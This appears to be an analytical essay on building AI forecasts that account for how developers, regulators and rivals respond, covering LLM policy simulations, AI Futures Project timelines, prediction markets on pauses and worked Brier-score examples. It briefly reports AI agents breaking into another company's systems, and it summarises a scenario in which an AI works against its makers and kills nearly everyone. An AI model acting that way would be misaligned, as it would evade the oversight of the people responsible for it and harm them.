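| How the model makes the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| One joint prediction for all actors | 0.77 |
| A separate agent for each actor | 0.65 |
| Separate agents that see each other's answers and revise once | 0.64 |
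| Separate agents after three rounds of messages | 0.70 |

This seems to contradict Green, whose role-players did better than people judging a conflict as a whole. But Green's participants predicted a decision, while these models predict who gains. Le and colleagues point out that gains and losses are often relative. A rule that restricts online platforms may benefit consumers, and a model that assesses both groups together can identify this more easily than one that takes only a platform's perspective.

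The agents also hardly negotiated. In a simulation of the 2022 controls on chip exports to China, 13 agents argued for ten rounds and changed position at only 14 of 760 opportunities. Across the wider tests, agents addressed 77% of their appeals to others who already agreed with them. Unlike Green's students, who had to reach a decision together, these agents could repeat their positions indefinitely. Even the improvement to 0.70 may not be reliable, because in a separate test on 20 measures, agents that worked alone scored 0.735 and none of three ways of exchanging messages improved on that.

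Evidence about past behaviour helped more than conversation. Detailed descriptions of what each actor wants and fears raised the score of separate agents for two models but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.45 for a third, DeepSeek-V3. When the researchers added examples of how earlier measures had affected comparable actors, all three models scored between 0.70 and 0.72. The examples work somewhat like structured analogies, though the researchers choose them rather than an expert doing so.

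The models did poorly at predicting what each actor will do, which is the most relevant question for forecasts of adaptation. The main evaluation scores predicted impacts but not predicted actions. In an appendix, Le and colleagues test predicted actions on 2,466 pairs of a measure and an actor, with 15 kinds of action such as complying, lobbying or suing. The best model scored 0.25 out of 1, compared with 0.12 for predicting that everyone complies. In a related test, the same model recognised only 1% of the cases in which an actor had taken no public action. A forecaster who relied on it would expect almost every actor to respond, which is the reverse of sleepwalk bias.

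The chip simulation also let the 13 agents propose joint projects. They formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. When the researchers instructed each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. The agents then agreed on, for example, a class of weaker chips that both sides could verify and trade. Le and colleagues conclude that the division is a strong default that the instruction can override. Neither result, 0 of 77 or 37 of 72 (51%), is therefore an estimate of the chance of cooperation. The US and China did agree in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, though the agents had discussed a different issue.

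GPS-Bench also tests whether a model can predict which measures pass. It scores predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on measures that passed and measures that failed, so guessing gives 0.5. Predicting from the jurisdiction alone scores 0.86, because some governments adopt most of their measures in the collection and others adopt few. A model given a description of the measure scores 0.80. Adding earlier events raises its score to 0.89, which is 0.03 above the score from jurisdiction alone.

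Even those three points may come from leaked answers. The researchers removed phrases such as "signed into law", but found that the summaries still revealed the outcome of most American bills. When given only the titles of 329 American bills, models scored between 0.51 and 0.55. The main model, an old version of GPT-3.5, was supposed to have no training data from after September 2021, yet it answered four of six direct questions about outcomes from 2023 or later. Le and colleagues have recorded 68 predictions about measures still pending, and plan to score them after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

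## Building a forecast that includes responses

Le and colleagues wrote down their predictions about pending measures and set a date for scoring them. Forecasts of AI progress seldom treat responses this way. The best-known ones either leave responses out or include one possible response as part of a story. There are few public forecasting questions about pauses and laws, and they attract few forecasters and little money. Anyone who wants a probability that accounts for responses therefore usually has to estimate it themselves.

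### Timelines that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project regularly estimates when AI will reach certain milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

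In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) stated that its forecasts would from then on be "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervention to slow AI down, for example. The forecasters admitted that they had been unclear about this before. Their supplementary materials had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, but they had hardly thought about it, and some of them had assumed the opposite. The earlier dates therefore don't all rest on the same assumptions.

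A simplified version of their model shows how completely the condition removes responses. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months,

so the milestone arrives around May 2028. No term in this calculation stands for an accident, a law or a pause.

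A forecast of what will actually happen has to include how developers and regulators respond. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, puts the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60% under the group's condition. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a slowdown large enough to halve that figure. Including this possibility lowers the forecast to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51, or 51%.

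The group argues that its condition makes the forecasts more informative than trying to guess how likely various slowdowns are. People who disagree about politics can at least share the technical estimate. The model also now simulates the leading company's training run, so a forecaster can use it to estimate how much a policy that restricts computing power would delay AI, though still not how likely that policy is. However, the condition makes the forecasts harder to test. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, so the condition was already slightly false. If the Automated Coder arrives late, the forecasters could blame either their model or the pauses.

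In July 2026 the same group proposed an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* quotes Kokotajlo as saying it is good to recommend the right policy "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". The 2040 date is a recommendation and the 2028 date is based on nobody slowing down, so neither is the date the group expects after accounting for how people will respond.

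### *AI 2027* and its grades

*AI 2027*, which the group published in April 2025, did include responses. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. China's government reacts in mid-2026 by concentrating the country's AI research. In late 2027, evidence emerges that OpenBrain's newest AI is working against its makers, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues and the AI kills nearly everyone, while in the other, the committee slows development and people keep control.

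The scenario attaches no probability to either vote. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland describes a trade-off between plausibility and detail. A vague claim is more likely to be true, but a specific story can be useful even if it is unlikely. Much like a tabletop exercise, the story gives a forecaster possible reactions and a reason for each.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares what the scenario predicted for 2025 with what happened. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but progress on the numerical ones ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure gives equal weight to each category of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of them (7) concern computing power. The best score on a well-known coding benchmark was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast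 of 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion.

By August 2026 the group put the pace at 70–90%. These grades mostly measure technology and business, and the story was less accurate about responses. The forecasters concluded that China's government had probably not consolidated the country's AI projects. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the level of security that OpenBrain has by that point in the story, since neither was secure against its own AI agents. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public mind, although they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

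The group uses the grades to speed up or slow down the rest of the story. At 75% of the story's pace, an event due 15 months after publication should come after 20 months, which moves China's reaction from July to December 2026. August was therefore a little early to judge that prediction wrong. This adjustment suits trends better than government decisions, because a government that hasn't acted may be late or may never act. Nobody can grade either of the two endings yet, because the date when they diverge hasn't arrived.

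Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario made a timing error in the other direction. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in October 2022, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out. A forecaster can't correct both errors by assuming that governments always act later than expected.

### Questions about pauses and laws

Several platforms have asked directly what companies and legislators will do. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) asked whether, before 2026, any of the three would announce a halt to all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* asked whether a substantive federal law on AI would be enacted before the same date. Kalshi, an exchange for bets on events, offers a contract that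 pays out if any of four developers pauses development or training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of all large training runs before 2026 (Metaculus) | 2.5% in 2025, from 85 forecasters | No such announcement |
| Substantive federal AI law before 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | About 4% in May 2025, 1% at the close | Did not happen |
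| Any pause for safety before 2027 (Kalshi) | 13% in June 2026 | OpenAI paused some training in August |

The May figure for the federal law follows from the change recorded in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025). Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* gives the price of the bet on a pause. On a plain reading of the contract terms in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, OpenAI's August pause was enough for the contract to resolve to yes. If so, a forecast of 13% would have a Brier score of 0.87² = 0.76. One such miss proves little, since events with a 13% chance should happen about one time in eight.

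Much of the difference between the forecasts of 2.5% and 13% comes from the wording of the questions. The Metaculus question required a halt to every large training run at one company, while the bet on Kalshi covered any model and any research. OpenAI's two-week pause in August fits Kalshi's wording much better than Metaculus's. It is also hard to judge whether Kalshi's wording has been met. According to Longterm Wiki, traders complained that companies routinely delay releases for safety without calling it a pause, and the bet depends on whether the *New York Times* confirms a pause.

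Little money was at stake. Longterm Wiki gives the market's volume as about $27,000, whereas Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on the release of a single OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million. The people with the best information also can't legally trade on it, because the trading rules exclude the developers' employees and anyone with inside knowledge. Drew adds that companies are trying to stop staff from betting on confidential information. This is fair to other traders, but it means that the market's price for a pause comes from people who have to guess the developer's reaction function.

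Surveys reach better-placed people, but they go out of date quickly. The survey behind the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) closed on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, so its respondents did not yet know about the largest AI incident of the year. Other surveys cover periods too long to score soon. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) report that respondents thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, asked foreign policy experts about 2035, and the experts agreed that nobody is prepared to govern the capabilities that could be coming.

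### Seven steps

None of these sources supplies a ready-made forecast for a particular decision. The following procedure builds one from smaller judgements.

1. Fix the question and its conditions. Write down what counts as a yes, by what date, and who decides.
2. List the actors who could change the answer, and the options open to each. Include doing nothing.
3. Estimate each reaction from precedent, written commitments and incentives.
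4. Add delays. Ask whether each reaction could take effect before the deadline.
5. Allow one round of replies, in which the other actors respond to the first reaction.
6. Combine the branches by multiplying along each one and adding up the results.
7. Record the numbers with the reasons for them, and score them when the outcome is known.

The federal-law question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative is a good model for the first step. To count, a law had to mention AI explicitly, create binding requirements, and go beyond general rules on technology. Executive orders, research funding and definitions did not count. The question's writers also explained in advance why they would not count the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing AI-generated intimate images without consent. When Trump signed the act in May 2025, nobody needed to argue about whether the answer was now yes.

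Stopping after one round of replies is a compromise, because more rounds would be more realistic but each adds estimates with less evidence behind them. A forecaster whose published number will influence the actors also has to look for a fixed point, which is a number that remains the forecaster's best estimate after accounting for the effect of publishing it.

### Will the developer release its next model?

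Suppose the question is whether a developer will release its next model within six months. The forecaster must first define "release". OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-6 Astra, for example, might not have counted if the question had required full public access. Here a release means that any paying customer can use the model. A static forecast based on the developer's release schedule is 0.90.

The actors are the developer, a regulator and a rival. The forecaster puts the chance of a serious incident before the planned release at 0.5, leaving out later incidents because they can't delay the release. After an incident, the developer pauses with probability 0.6.

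That 0.6 could come from precedent. OpenAI paused training after two incidents in 2026, and Anthropic suspended some training after finding three break-ins. But xAI released Grok 4 about a day after an earlier version of its chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. That makes three pauses in four cases. With so few cases, a forecaster can use Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, giving (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.67. A slightly lower figure is reasonable because outsiders are less likely to hear of an incident when the developer carries on as normal. Written commitments add little here, because the safety frameworks mostly concern capabilities, not incidents.

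If the developer pauses, it releases the model in time with probability 0.3. If it does not pause, the regulator blocks the release with probability 0.2. Italy's order against ChatGPT in 2023 shows that regulators can do this, although no American authority blocked a model after the incidents of summer 2026. If neither happens, the chance of a release in time is 0.9, as in the static forecast.

| What happens | Chance | Release in time | Product |
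|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.450 |
| Incident, developer pauses | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.090 |
| Incident, no pause, regulator blocks | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Incident, no pause, no block | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.144 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.684 |

The adaptive forecast is about 0.68 before the rival responds. If the rival responds once, by releasing a competing model during half of the pauses, the developer's chance of releasing in time rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in those cases. The developer's average chance after a pause is then 0.4, so the second row contributes 0.120 instead of 0.090, and the forecast rises to about 0.71.

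The delay deserves the most scrutiny. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused parts of its work on Astra but would eventually release it. The release began 27 days after OpenAI first announced its concerns. OpenAI's pause in September lasted 11 days. If pauses are usually this short, a developer with two months to spare will still meet a six-month deadline, and the 0.3 in the table is too low. Replacing it with 0.6 gives a forecast of 0.77. But OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results, which suggests a developer may hold a model back for much longer than any pause in training.

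The forecaster can find out which judgements deserve more research by changing one number at a time. The forecast starts at 0.714. Raising the chance of an incident by 0.1 lowers it by 0.037, while the same increase in the chance of meeting the deadline after a pause raises it by 0.030. Raising the chance that the developer pauses by 0.1 changes the forecast by 0.016, and doing the same for the chance that the rival releases a model changes it by 0.006. So the forecaster should study how often incidents occur and how long pauses last before studying the rival.

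### When 0.71 scores better than 0.90

The adaptive forecast is an improvement only if the responses it includes actually occur. If the developer releases its model in time, a forecast of 0.90 has a Brier score of 0.01 and a forecast of 0.71 has a score of about 0.08. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.81 and about 0.50. The table gives each forecast's average score over many similar questions, depending on how often developers release in time.

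| Share released in time | Average score of 0.90 | Average score of 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.330 | 0.252 |
| 70% | 0.250 | 0.210 |
| 80% | 0.170 | 0.168 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.126 |

The forecast closer to the true share has the lower Brier score on average. The midpoint between 0.714 and 0.90 is about 0.81, so the adaptive forecast scores better on average only if such releases happen less than about 81% of the time. A forecaster who adds responses that seldom occur will do worse than one who ignores them.

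One outcome can't show which forecast was better. Even if the adaptive forecast of 0.714 is exactly right, the static forecast scores better on a single question 71% of the time, because it scores better whenever the model is released. Over ten independent questions of this kind, the static forecast would still score better overall about 17% of the time. It takes roughly a hundred questions before the adaptive forecaster's advantage is likely to be clearly distinguishable from luck.

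This is a good reason to record the branches as well as the total. If an incident occurs and the developer pauses, the forecaster can immediately score the 0.6 probability of a pause, and learns something about how the developer reacts even if the model later appears on time. It also helps to record the reasons for the forecast, because a forecaster who expected a pause due to public pressure should be less confident next time if the pause came before the public knew of the incident.

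### Conditional probabilities and effects

In the example, the chance of a release in time is 0.40 after a pause and about 0.85 without one. This gap of 0.45 overstates the effect of pausing, because every pause follows an incident, whereas most of the cases without a pause had no incident. Among cases with an incident, the chance without a pause is 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9), so the gap shrinks to 0.32. Even that may overstate the effect, because developers are more likely to pause after the worst incidents, which may delay the release whether or not they pause. This problem is called confounding, where a third factor influences both the condition and the outcome.

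Confounding can reverse the apparent effect of a policy in a conditional market, where people bet on an outcome given some condition and get their money back if the condition is not met. Suppose there are two markets on whether AI will cause a major accident in 2028, one conditional on Congress passing a safety law in 2027 and the other on Congress not passing it. Congress is more likely to pass the law if there are alarming signs, and the law reduces the risk by a fifth whether or not there are such signs.

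| | Chance of this situation | Chance of a law | Accident without a law | Accident with a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming signs | 40% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| No alarming signs | 60% | 10% | 10% | 8% |

Alarming signs are present in 80% of the cases where Congress passes a law (0.24 out of 0.30), so traders should price an accident in those cases at 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 8% ≈ 34%. The signs are present in only 23% of the cases where it passes no law, so the right price there is about 19%. Passing the law regardless of the signs would lower the average risk from 26% to 21%, but a legislator comparing the two prices would think that the law nearly doubles the risk. The traders have made no mistake, because the prices are correct estimates of the risk after learning whether Congress has passed a law.

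*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts partly because they would show decision-makers how much they could affect a risk. They show this only when nothing else influences both the decision and the risk. For example, a pair of Metaculus forecasts put artificial general intelligence about two years later if three laboratories constrained their capabilities. If laboratories are more willing to accept limits when they think they are close to a dangerous system, that gap understates the delay the limits would cause. Metaculus also ran an exercise with the Future of Life Institute to identify the most impactful actions for steering towards a good future, but ranking those actions by conditional forecasts alone could lead to choosing the wrong ones.

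Forecasters can partly correct for confounding by estimating the effect separately for alarming and calm situations, as in the table, or by stating the condition so that it reveals little, for instance by asking about a law that passes or fails by one vote. A regulator could also make some small decisions at random and count only the bets on those. A forecaster who only wants to know whether the model will be released needs none of these remedies, because multiplying and adding along the branches requires ordinary conditional probabilities, with the confounding left in. Confounding becomes a problem when someone uses the same probabilities to decide what to do.

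### Long chains of guesses

A model with more branches includes more of what could happen, but every added number may be wrong. Suppose a forecast is the product of several independent estimates, each typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.2. With three estimates, the result is typically off by a factor of about 1.4, and with ten by about 1.8. If all ten estimates are too high, or all are too low, the result is off by a factor of about 6.

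METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes this criticism of the AI Futures Project's main model, which has 33 parameters where METR's alternative has 8. Changing one of the 33, which describes whether each further doubling of AI's abilities gets easier, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR grants that detailed modelling is somewhat necessary because the world is complex, and that a detailed model can be more accurate. The AI Futures Project has since given most weight to a method that depends less on this parameter.

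Agreement between several long chains is less reassuring than it looks, because the chains may share a bias. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of extrapolating gave him nearly the same date. He had guessed the parameters without calculating the results, but his guesses may all lean the same way, and the group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views. Lifland handles the problem by adjusting the model's answer for what it leaves out. The group's earlier model gave December 2028 for a milestone similar to the Automated Coder, and he moved his own median to 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate.

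In the release example, a sensible limit is to add a branch only if it could change the forecast by more than a few hundredths and some evidence supports its numbers. The rival's reply barely qualifies, because it changes the forecast by 0.03.

### Counting a response twice

The static forecast of 0.90 has to mean the chance of a release when there is no incident. If the forecaster instead took it from the developer's record, that average probably already includes periods with incidents and pauses, so subtracting for incidents would count the response twice.

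To avoid this, the forecaster has to separate past periods with an incident from those without one. Suppose that a fifth of past periods included an incident, and that the developer released in time in 53% of those, the figure the branches give once the rival has replied. For the overall record to be 90%, it must have released in time in about 99% of the other periods, because 0.8 × 0.993 + 0.2 × 0.528 ≈ 0.90. If the chance of an incident has now risen to 0.5, the right forecast is 0.5 × 0.993 + 0.5 × 0.528 ≈ 0.76, rather than 0.71. If the chance were still a fifth, the forecast would be 0.90 again, the same as without modelling responses. Departing from the record is justified when the pressure, or the way actors respond to it, has changed.

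Trends also contain responses. Halstead considers whether poor judgement and unreliable behaviour in AI systems will hold back the Automated Coder. He notes that these problems have already reduced how much AI helps programmers, so the trend in his data should include their effects. He would lengthen the forecast further only if the problems held back progress more than before, which he thinks is plausible.

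### A likely response may still be inadequate

A forecast needs separate probabilities for whether a developer will pause and whether the pause will solve the problem, because a forecaster who is confident of the first can easily assume the second. If the developer in the example pauses after 60% of incidents, and 40% of pauses last long enough to fix the fault, only 24% of incidents lead to a repair. Forecasts of regulation likewise need separate probabilities for whether a rule will be announced and whether it will be enforced.

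Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes a similar distinction. According to Axios, she welcomed the company's August pause but argued that pacing depends on whether developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than on a fixed delay. Axios added that nothing guaranteed they would. It also reported that OpenAI's heads of ethics and of safety systems had recently left, along with two other senior people who had worked on safety. Such departures are weak evidence of whether a company will pause, but they may affect how well it uses the time.

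Adequacy also depends on the question. If the question is whether the model will appear within six months, a forecast can treat a short, useless pause the same as a short, effective one. That difference may matter more than anything else if the question is whether the model will cause harm.

### When to use the base rate

A plain base rate is better than an elaborate forecast if there are many comparable cases and nothing important has changed, because the base rate already includes the usual responses at their usual strength. It is also better if no response could take effect before the deadline. For example, in December 2025, with 19 days left, forecasters didn't need to model how Congress behaves to put the chance of a federal AI law at 1%.

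Even if an event has never happened, its record can provide a useful base rate. In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) noted that no federal law had established broad powers to regulate AI or prohibited any of its uses. Applying Laplace's rule to the seven years from 2018 to 2024 takes one line of arithmetic and gives (0 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 11% a year, which is about 8% for the last eight months of 2025. The crowd on the RAND platform forecast about 4% in May. Both forecasts were close to the outcome.

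The Foundation for American Innovation's *Will there be major AI legislation before 2025?* argues against relying on such records. It says that change comes slowly and then all at once, and that Congress "can turn on a dime" if its leaders want it to, as it did when Covid arrived in 2020. Congress passed no major AI law before 2025, but the argument is sound for the year after a shock. It is a better reason to use a base rate drawn from what legislatures did after comparable shocks than to abandon base rates.

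Base rates fail when the pressure has no precedent. Before 2026, no frontier developer was known to have paused training because its own agents had broken into another company. A forecaster using a base rate from earlier years would have put the chance of a pause close to zero and missed the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. By the end of the year there were a few cases to count, though nearly all came from two companies under unusual scrutiny.

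When the evidence doesn't favour either approach, averaging the two forecasts limits the possible error. The part of the average Brier score that a forecaster can control is the squared distance between the forecast and the true frequency. If the true frequency is either 0.90 or 0.71, choosing the wrong one adds about 0.036 to the average score, while forecasting their average, 0.805, adds only about 0.009.
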